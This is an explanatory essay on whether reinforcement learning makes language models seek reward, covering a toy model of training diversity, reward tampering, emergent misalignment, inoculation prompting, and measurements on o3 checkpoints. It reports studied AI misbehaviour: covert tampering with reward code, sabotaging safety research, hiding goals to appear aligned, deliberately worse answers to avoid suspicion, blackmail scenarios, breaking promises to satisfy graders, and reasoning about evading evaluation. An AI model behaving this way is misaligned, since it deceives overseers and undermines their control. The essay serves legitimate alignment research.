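| Chance of thinking about reward, p | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 | 0.00198 |
| Skill when thinking about reward, s₁ | 0.6 | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.0024 |
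| Local skill, s₂ | 0.4 | 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.2376 |

The step for local skill is 120 times the step for p. By the time local skill has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of thinking about reward has risen only from 1% to about 1.003%. After that, ordinary attempts do better than those in which the model thinks about reward, so training starts to make such thoughts rarer. Thinking about reward had a clear advantage at first, but it was too rare for training to reinforce it much before the advantage disappeared.

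According to the essay, reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it starts with a higher skill while the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts without an advantage but improves much faster. One reader thought the second possibility was a useful addition to Mallen's model. A model that explicitly thinks about reward might explore more effectively and so improve quickly, even if its first attempts are poor. The reader added that the opposite is also plausible, because motives tied to a particular task may make its best strategies easier to notice.

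### Why the number of environments matters

Developers train language models in many environments, which may be graded in different ways. In one, a verifier searches for a number; in another, a set of tests tries only three inputs; in a third, a reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone. A model that exploited all of these by habit would have to learn a separate trick for each, whereas learning to work out what the grader checks could help in every environment.

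In the simplest version, all environments share the same p, while each has its own local skill. With 120 environments, the steps for p add up to 120 × 0.00198 = 0.2376, which equals the step for local skill in any one of them. Equal initial rates don't guarantee that reward-seeking will win. If s₁ stays at 0.6, p only reaches about 1.6% before the local skills catch up. The model needs about 310 environments to be thinking about reward in half of its attempts by then.

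If the skill of exploiting graders also transfers, every environment improves the same s₁ as well as the same p, and with 120 environments thinking about reward does come to dominate. *Physics of RL* likewise concludes, in general terms, that when the skill transfers well, a large enough number of environments will usually favour reward-seeking, even if a smaller number would not.

The essay's main result is that "critical diversity", the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins, is higher when the model starts out thinking about reward less often. The relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The illustration above behaves the same way. With s₁ fixed at 0.6, lowering the starting chance of thinking about reward from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of environments needed to reach half of all attempts about tenfold, from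 about 310 to about 3,060.

So a very low starting rate gives little protection if developers keep adding environments. The essay also tested a version in which environments had different starting values and learning rates, and learning carried over more between similar environments. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments showed the same kind of relationship, as long as thinking about reward helped on average and didn't transfer worse than local skill. The specific numbers of environments mean little, because the simulations rescaled the distances between environments to keep the results in a convenient range.

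With fixed labels, diversity would have the opposite effect. Thinking about the loss can't beat accurate prediction, so s₁ is at best equal to s₂, in which case the step for p is zero. If thinking about the loss lowers the score by one mark in a hundred, the step is negative, and sharing p across 120 environments makes it 120 times as negative. The parallel is loose, because the model doesn't sample its own reasoning in ordinary finetuning, so p would have to describe computations inside the network. But it suggests that adding more kinds of labelled data wouldn't favour score-seeking the way adding more graders might.

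### Objections to the toy model

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. It assumes that every attempt either involves thinking about reward or doesn't, and that the model's skill can eventually reach the same maximum either way. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward, and that the effects of different environments simply add up. The model trains in all environments at once, although the essay reports that a gradual progression to harder ones gave similar results.

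According to the essay, reward-seeking would probably win more easily if ordinary skill also helped a model that thinks about reward. A coding agent that has worked out what the tests check still has to write a program that passes them, so thinking about reward can hardly be separate from ordinary skill. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if thinking about reward works only because the model already has the ordinary skill, it may not be worth learning, since the model could just improve that skill. The conclusions differ because the commenter counts the effort of learning and using an extra skill, which the toy model leaves out.

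Thinking about reward could incur a considerable length penalty. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to almost any prompt involving reward with very long reasoning about what the environment is really for, including guesses about what its developers want it to think they want. If a developer penalizes length and the penalty for the extra reasoning is 0.25, thinking about reward in the worked example would earn 0.35 instead of 0.6. That is less than the 0.4 from ordinary attempts, so the step for p would become negative. *Physics of RL* sets such penalties aside when it claims that reward-seeking is always fit under reinforcement learning. It also assumes that the model is intelligent enough, and the grader predictable enough, for the model to work out what earns reward.

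Another commenter pointed out that a skill, such as arithmetic or checking one's work, can be useful in many environments without having anything to do with reward. This limits what the diversity result can show about reward-seeking in particular. If p were the chance that a model checks its work, the equations would be the same, and more environments would make checking spread. The essay itself says that much of its argument could apply to other ways of thinking, such as seeking power as a means to an end. The mathematics supports the broader conclusion that diverse training favours habits that help in many environments. Reward-seeking competes with honest habits of that kind, and its success depends on how often graders reward something that careful work wouldn't produce.

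The toy model's definition of reward-seeking also caused some confusion. A commenter imagined an AI rewarded according to a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might overwrite the reward in its own computer's memory, or leave it alone and force the user to exercise forever. Both plans need foresight, but only the first involves changing the scoring process. The essay's author replied that the model wasn't meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones, or to specify whether the AI thinks of reward as a number in memory or as what a grader wants. An AI that thinks about its grader might give helpful exercise advice because it expects a good grader to like that. A higher p therefore means that the AI thinks about grading more often, but doesn't by itself predict reward tampering.

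Commenters also questioned the essay's claim that an AI must think about reward before it can pretend to be aligned. One reader agreed that an AI protecting its goals from reinforcement learning has to consider how the reward will affect them, but thought an AI could also pretend for other reasons. For example, it might behave well in a safety test to avoid being judged unsafe and kept out of use, without thinking about how training assigns reward.

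*Physics of RL* proposes testing the equations in experiments with small language models, because it considers it hopeless to test them on existing training runs, where too many things change at once. Researchers would choose environments in which thinking about the grader helps, then use supervised finetuning to make a model think about the grader often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit. They would train some copies in one environment and others in many, and measure how much each skill carries over to environments left out of training. If the essay is right, the copies trained in more environments should need less of this finetuning before reward-seeking takes over.

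## What reward hacking and reward tampering show about motives

Language models often earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend. Turner warns that this doesn't show they want reward, because researchers have used "reward hacking" for two different behaviors since a 2016 paper defined the term broadly. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as writing out every number from 1 to 100 for the careless verifier. The other is reward optimization, in which a model pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Such a model might edit the verifier so that everything passes, or search for the text its reward model rates highest, even if that text is gibberish.

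In December 2025, Turner considered nearly all the hacking seen in language models to be specification gaming. He had drafted a post admitting that some of his 2022 predictions were wrong, but then realised that the predictions concerned only reward optimization.

Some behaviour falls between the two. A model may list the numbers because it has worked out that the verifier will accept them, without valuing reward for its own sake or trying to change the verifier. Turner would call this specification gaming, but Højmark and colleagues would count it as reward-seeking.

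### Habits and stated reasons

A model can also list numbers from habit, without any idea that a verifier exists. It might have picked up the habit from homework forums where people post several guesses, and training would strengthen it whenever a list passed. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a small test environment for reward hacking, argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimization pressure can produce hacking in otherwise well-behaved models. The developer could test for the habit by telling the model that the verifier now reads only the last line. A model that was keeping track of the verifier would stop listing, while one acting from habit would continue.

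The model's written reasoning might seem to offer an easier test. Suppose it writes, "To get higher reward, I should list all the numbers." Turner gives four possible readings:

- The model uses "reward" loosely to mean doing well, as a student might talk about marks.
- It is repeating a pattern from pretraining, where AI systems in the text often reason about reward.
- It wants the reward as a means to something else, such as staying in use.
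- It values the reward itself.

Only the last is what Turner argued against in 2022. All four can lead to the same sentence and the same list of numbers.

Højmark and colleagues add that a model can act on beliefs about its grader that it never states, and that its stated reasoning often doesn't clearly match its final action. In one of their examples, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Taken at face value, the model gave up some of its score to avoid being caught, which fits the third reading better than the fourth. But a model imitating a cheating character from a novel might write the same thing.

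### From flattery to reward tampering

Editing the code that computes the reward seems to be better evidence that a model wants reward than hacking a test is. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that learn milder forms of gaming go on to edit this code. They trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. Early on, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views or flattering the user's work, and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final test gave the model access to the code for its own reward, which it had never been able to edit in training.

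The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in 7 of them. A comparison model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner gives a lower count of 8 in about 33,000. On either count, the model did not change its reward in more than 99.8% of trials.

Turner takes this as support for his prediction that models trained with reinforcement learning won't mainly pursue the reward signal. Anthropic had led the model towards tampering step by step, and the reward function was clearly broken, yet the model almost never tampered with it. The rate is also about 500 times lower than the 70% threshold Turner set for a reward optimizer.

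The comparison model supports a more worrying reading, that training on flattery and checklists seems to have produced a behaviour nobody trained directly. It never tampered, but would have done so about 137 times if it had tampered as often as the fully trained model. If a developer included the final test in training, 10,000 attempts would contain between two and fourteen cases of tampering, depending on whose count is right. A reward can strengthen a behaviour only if the model tries it, as with Turner's blueberry, so rewarding these few cases might make tampering more common.

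Neither reading settles the motive. The model had already been rewarded for altering a checklist, and the reward code is another record of its performance. A general habit of making such records show success would lead to some tampering, whether or not the model cared about reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes hacks that spread from task to task as "portable proxy optimization", in which the model keeps optimizing a stand-in for success even when the task or the grader changes. If the model represents that stand-in as what its grader checks, Højmark and colleagues would call the model reward-seeking, even though it tampers only once in several hundred trials.

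### From hacking to other kinds of misbehaviour

Learning to hack rewards can also change how a model behaves on tasks where it has no opportunity to hack. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

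MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found the same effect with reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about some hacks, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments vulnerable to those hacks. The model learned to hack, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide them and appear aligned.

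Safety training on ordinary chat prompts hid much of this misbehaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Wanting a high score doesn't explain these results well. The graders in training rewarded passing tests, not sabotage, so a model that had learned only to please them should have no particular reason to sabotage safety research. It seems more likely that the model had come to act like the kind of character who cheats and does other bad things too. The persona account of Marks and colleagues would predict something like this.

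### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried inoculation prompting. They told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in this setting, and removed that statement for the tests. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

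Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and a system prompt that hinted at ways to pass. Their main measure was the average of ten misalignment scores, including one from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Without inoculation, the models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With an inoculation prompt that began "Your only goal is to pass the tests" and described hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, models still learned to hack but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

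They also tried to give the model this view of hacking before reinforcement learning, by finetuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws in training environments. The model adopted the view convincingly, defending hacking in debates and approving of its own hacked solutions. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher in every run than those of models that had not been trained on the documents.

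The model said that hacking was fine, yet learning to hack affected it as if hacking were bad, which is another reason to be careful with what models say about themselves. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents couldn't undo this link and may even have strengthened it. In a separate run, they used documents to link hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, which had no strong prior connection to hacking. After learning to hack, that model gave more answers reflecting that preference.

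Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment. The documents raised misalignment somewhat even before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the models trained on the documents still ended up more misaligned when that scenario was excluded. Inoculation prompting is not fully reliable. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

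### Inoculation with labels

Inoculation prompting also works when a model learns from fixed examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. On three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of reward hacking, training with a prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

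Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so that training changes the model less. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.9 when told to. With cross-entropy loss, the initial push towards the Spanish answer is one minus its probability, so the instruction reduces it from 0.99 to 0.10. The model is then less likely to learn to speak Spanish everywhere.

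The meaning of the training prompt matters more than the fact that it differs from the test prompt. A prompt worded like an effective one but with no mention of flawed code did nothing to prevent misalignment from training on insecure code. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as telling the model to speak Spanish. The same approach worked less well for Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

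In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Without inoculation, the model learned to hack. With two of the four training prompts that asked for such programs, it wrote correct solutions more often than before training. Presumably it had learned some useful Python from the bad examples and had learned to hack only when asked. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse.

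Across four sets of experiments, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This pattern did not hold for the small Qwen model, because none of the prompts made it hack before training. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that the protection may weaken with longer training. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked.

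### When the behaviour comes back

A model that treats hacking as something to do only on request may also treat other prompts as requests. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained model behaved well with no system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers when given instructions as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not make the original model give misaligned answers.

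Another experiment trained a model on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the training format. Dubiński and colleagues then tested inoculation by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This almost eliminated the behaviour in nine of ten training runs when the model had no system prompt. When they restored the instruction, the model answered "Hitler" nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the behaviour back, though results varied greatly between runs.

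Two later papers suggest that these triggers depend more on how the model represents a prompt than on the prompt's wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that recovered more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal states closer to those produced by the original training prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to mid-training, using a made-up token to mark the unsafe setting. All the related prompts tested raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

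In most of their inoculation experiments, Dubiński and colleagues used answers that the model hadn't written. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, usually with reasoning, so they also tested these features separately. They trained models to give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers, and then used the same prompt with unrelated questions.

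| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers with the training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written after reasoning that was then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Both features helped, although a Qwen model gained little from training on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues think these features partly explain why inoculation worked so well for MacDiarmid and colleagues. They also suspect that reward hacking is easier to excuse than insecure code or a Nazi persona, because pretraining links it less strongly with malice. All their experiments used supervised finetuning, so it is unclear how much conditional misalignment remains after reinforcement learning.

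MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding the permission to hack afterwards, by rewriting the prompts of finished attempts and finetuning on the result. This didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour, possibly because the reasoning that led to the hack stayed the same. A model that reads the permission before its attempt can reason that it is following instructions, and training may then strengthen that reasoning.

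### The same reward, different motives

Jose and Stastny trained models with and without inoculation on the same problems and rewarded them for passing the same faulty tests. Both groups learned to hack, but only the models without inoculation became more willing to do things like blackmail people and frame colleagues. The reward can't explain this difference, because both groups earned the same reward for the same behaviour. The groups differed in the prompt they read while hacking, and so presumably in whether they treated the hack as cheating or as doing what they were told.

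The inoculation experiments weaken the claim that reinforcement learning selects for score-seeking whenever a grader rewards hacking. Mallen's behavioral selection model already allowed for several motives that earn the same reward. The experiments show that a developer can influence which of these motives training favours by changing a sentence in the prompt, without changing the grader. This works with labels as well as rewards, so it isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

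The claim is stronger where thinking about the grader earns more reward than any fixed habit, as when every environment has a different flaw. Training then reinforces such thinking even if the model regards hacking as acceptable. An inoculation prompt might encourage it, since a model told that its only goal is to pass the tests has good reason to work out what they check. Training with such a prompt could make the model more obedient, more attentive to graders, or both.

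Jose and Stastny's evaluations can't distinguish these outcomes, because a model could refuse to blackmail anyone and still write whatever it thinks its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues measured score-seeking more directly and found that training gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Running the same test on a copy trained with an inoculation prompt would show whether inoculation reduces score-seeking or only the malice that can come with it.

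## Measuring reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues tested their belief-based definition of reward-seeking on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. At four points in its reinforcement learning, they changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

The easiest way to give a model a belief is to put it in the prompt, for example by writing that the grader prefers double quotation marks. But a capable model may not believe the prompt, or may suspect a test and do what it guesses the tester wants. In one trial, GPT-5.5 read that the grader and the users preferred different styles, suspected a test and chose the users' style. The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model to predict invented documents in which the belief is true. When the model later gets a programming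 task, the prompt doesn't mention the grader's preferences.

### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a developer trains a model on documents about a grader that gives higher marks for double quotation marks, and the model begins to use them. The model might be trying to please the grader. It might instead be trying to please users, having inferred that they like double quotation marks because graders are supposed to reward what users want. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility belief transfer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the same study, mentions a third possibility, that the documents simply make double quotation marks more salient to the model.

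The first version of the test failed because of belief transfer. The researchers had built models to please a known authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, to check whether the test could identify that authority. They trained one of these models on documents about a fictional EU regulation that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python code. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions. The models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't use the test to tell whom a model was trying to please.

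The solution was to train two copies of the model on documents in which two authorities disagree. The first copy's documents describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks and a leadership that prefers single ones, and the second copy's documents describe the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use double quotation marks more often than the second. If it follows the leadership, the first copy will use them less often. If the documents affected the model only by mentioning quotation marks, the two copies would behave alike, because both sets of documents mention each style equally.

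The researchers report the result as a log-odds gap:

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − logit R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

Here f is a feature of the code (such as double quotation marks), G is the grader, D is the opposing authority, and R is the share of answers with the feature. The logit of R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the opposing authority.

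Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The difference is 50 percentage points, and the log-odds gap is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. If the rates were 99% and 90%, the difference would be only 9 points, but the log-odds gap would be about 2.4, because the odds would fall from 99:1 to 9:1. Using log-odds lets the researchers average features that start from very different rates. It also magnifies small changes near 0% and 100%, so they checked their main result in plain percentages too.

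### The invented documents

Højmark and colleagues used four authorities: an OpenAI program that grades code during reinforcement learning, people who use language models for programming, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. They expected the fictional EU regulations, which served as a control, to influence models the least. They also chose three matters of style that they considered neutral: whether to use list comprehensions or ordinary loops, whether to use double or single quotation marks, and whether to handle errors gracefully or let the program stop.

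For each combination of an authority and a preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, totalling around 10 million tokens. Each copy was finetuned on two of these sets, matched in length. In one document, an invented screencast script, solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of code quality checks. No document showed an AI model acting on the preferences, because a model could then have imitated the behaviour without taking the grader into account.

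For the models built to please a known authority, the new test usually identified the right authority. However, the model built to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

### The rise during o3's training

The o3 experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities, before OpenAI gave it any safety training. The four authorities form six pairs. Testing each pair with three style features in two directions required 36 finetuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total.

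The researchers gave these models 14 coding evaluations. The first consisted of short Python tasks, the second of programming exercises for an agent, the third of coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, and the fourth of a task that tempts the model to break a promise. The other ten each put a small programming task inside a scenario such as falsifying a compliance report or disabling a monitor. For the main result, the researchers looked only at code style in all 14.

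On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was compared with the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore done more than make the model respond to what it had read about authorities in general.

The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

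| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Promise-breaking task | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Exercises for an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the ten added tasks, 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader had a probability above 0.95. The rise is much less certain on the exercises for an agent, and it probably reversed on the ethical dilemmas in the comparison with users. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that these tasks may give the model less reason to think about its grader, or that the model may recall the invented documents less often while doing them.

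The probabilities of 1.000 overstate the certainty of the results because they account for the limited number of answers but not for variation between finetuning runs. Each rate comes from a single finetuned model, and another run might give a somewhat different rate. To check how much the rate varies, the researchers trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, five times on different selections of documents. Its final rate of list comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. The five selections shared more than 80% of their documents, though, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

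For the pairs without the grader, the probability of an increase was 0.623 for users against leadership, 0.835 for leadership against EU law and 0.980 for users against EU law. At least one of these control gaps therefore probably grew too, though by less.

### Honesty and the grader

The researchers also tested a preference with moral weight, since quotation marks matter little to anyone. In the promise-breaking task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and a supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

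One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who insist on honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders insist on.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

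Before reading any invented documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. Leadership that demanded honesty didn't make the checkpoint more honest overall when the grader rewarded finishing the task, but a grader that rewarded honesty almost eliminated the broken promises.

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who was asking for honesty. This makes the early figures harder to interpret, but it can't easily explain why the two copies of the late checkpoint differ so much.

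In one example from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it kept its word, so it should make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, produced the same pattern of a small gap early in training and a large one later. The honesty documents described situations similar to the promise-breaking task, so the results are weaker evidence about how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations than if the documents had covered very different ones.

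### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might have a larger gap because its reasoning refers to the invented documents more often. On the ten added tasks, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned an invented preference about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly and got none wrong, the average gap still rose against all three opponents, with probabilities of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks and none on several, so the check depends on very few answers.

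Several simpler explanations did not account for the rise. It remained when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length, used plain percentages, or included garbled answers. All four checkpoints could state the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but this applied to every authority, so it didn't favour the grader.

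Becoming a better programmer may lead a model to connect coding style with graders more readily than with company leaders or lawmakers, a possibility the results only partly rule out. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely related to code, but they haven't run this test. They point out that the gap also rose in scenarios unlike routine programming.

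The models' reasoning makes it less clear that they side with the grader against another authority. In the four original evaluations, the reasoning that mentioned an invented preference nearly always mentioned the grader's and hardly ever the opposing authority's. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that graders reward single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. This still counts as reward-seeking under the researchers' definition, but it is weaker evidence than the promise-breaking example that the model would knowingly defy its developers.

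### A test that did not show the rise

Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with the conflicting preferences stated in the prompt. Both the early and late checkpoints followed the grader, but the late one didn't do so more consistently. When the preferences appeared in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they appeared in the user's message, the gap against users grew from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap against leadership went from 50 to 48. Five other prompt-based tests were also inconclusive. The early checkpoint was ahead on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the last.

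The researchers think the late checkpoint was more likely to reason about the test itself, which made the connection between the grader's stated preference and the answer less clear. A separate benchmark showed that it was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its motives.

They trust the document-based test partly because it gave the result they expected, that more reinforcement learning leads to more reward-seeking. This isn't a good reason to prefer it, since the experiment is meant to find out whether reinforcement learning has this effect. They acknowledge that the flat results would also fit a model that hadn't become more reward-seeking.

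A better reason is that the prompt-based test was unstable. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons. After the researchers added one line encouraging models to think about what the task was testing, the gaps became −9 and −5. A measure that reverses so easily provides little evidence about how a disposition changes during training. Still, the evidence for a rise comes from one kind of test, and the prompt-based test, which is easier to run, doesn't confirm it.

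### Models trained to hack

As a further check, Højmark and colleagues ran the contrastive test on two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning, and on the same models before that training. The models were gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.5, from another developer. Redwood had trained them on programming tasks marked by unit tests, and both had learned to get reward by editing the test files. The table shows the gaps in the grader's favour, in percentage points, for list comprehensions on the short Python tasks.

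| Model | Comparison | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of three opponents | 33 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Users only | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of three opponents | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users only | 0 | 7 |

The models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders than a habit of editing test files. That habit can't explain these results, because the invented documents never mentioned it and the measure concerned code style. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more openly, which matches the sizes of the two changes.

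The gaps also grew on most of the other evaluations. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise-breaking task. It almost never wrote the kind of error handling the test measured, so the estimates were very uncertain. The documents also concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company. The small change in Kimi K2.5 could therefore mean that it seeks reward less, or that the documents described the wrong grader.

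The researchers suggest running the test repeatedly during training. A sudden rise in the gap might warn developers that a grader has begun to reward something they didn't intend, before the hacking becomes obvious. The researchers haven't yet shown that the test can give this warning in time.

### Reasoning about graders during training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of metagaming, which OpenAI published in March 2026, used the model's written reasoning to examine the same stage of o3's training. Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

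One form of metagaming is recognising an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On these evaluations, the share of o3's answers that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on evaluations of the model's abilities. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of evaluation.

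In the report-falsification scenario, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also wrote more about "reward" and searched more often for a grader in the files it could open. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever was assessing it.

Two matched scenarios suggest that incentives affect how much the model talks about being in an evaluation. In the first, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. In the second, a low score would prevent deployment, so the model has no reason to hide its abilities. Talk of being in an evaluation rose significantly over training only in the first scenario.

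Meanwhile, the observed rate of successful reward hacking across all training environments stayed very low. In the toy model discussed earlier, thoughts about reward spread only where they earn more reward, so here they may have earned it in some way other than hacking. For example, a programmer who works out which cases hidden tests will probably cover may write a better program. Thinking about graders could then spread through honest successes. OpenAI doesn't report whether answers with metagaming earned more reward than answers without it, which would help to test this explanation.

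The model from the o3 run also showed none of the malice that accompanied reward hacking in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests for emergent misalignment and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. In their own scenarios the model often took misaligned actions, but they never saw it adopt a malicious persona. A model can apparently become preoccupied with its grader without becoming malicious in general.

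### After alignment training

The finished version of o3 had received further training, including alignment training, and the effect on metagaming varied widely across scenarios. In a task where an honest model has to admit that it can't write the requested software, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the scenario where a high score prevents deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the report-falsification scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

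The last result could mean that the model learned to be honest for the right reasons, or that it still considers who is checking but no longer writes this down. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell these two explanations apart. Training directly against reasoning about who is checking could make this harder, because a model might learn to hide that reasoning.

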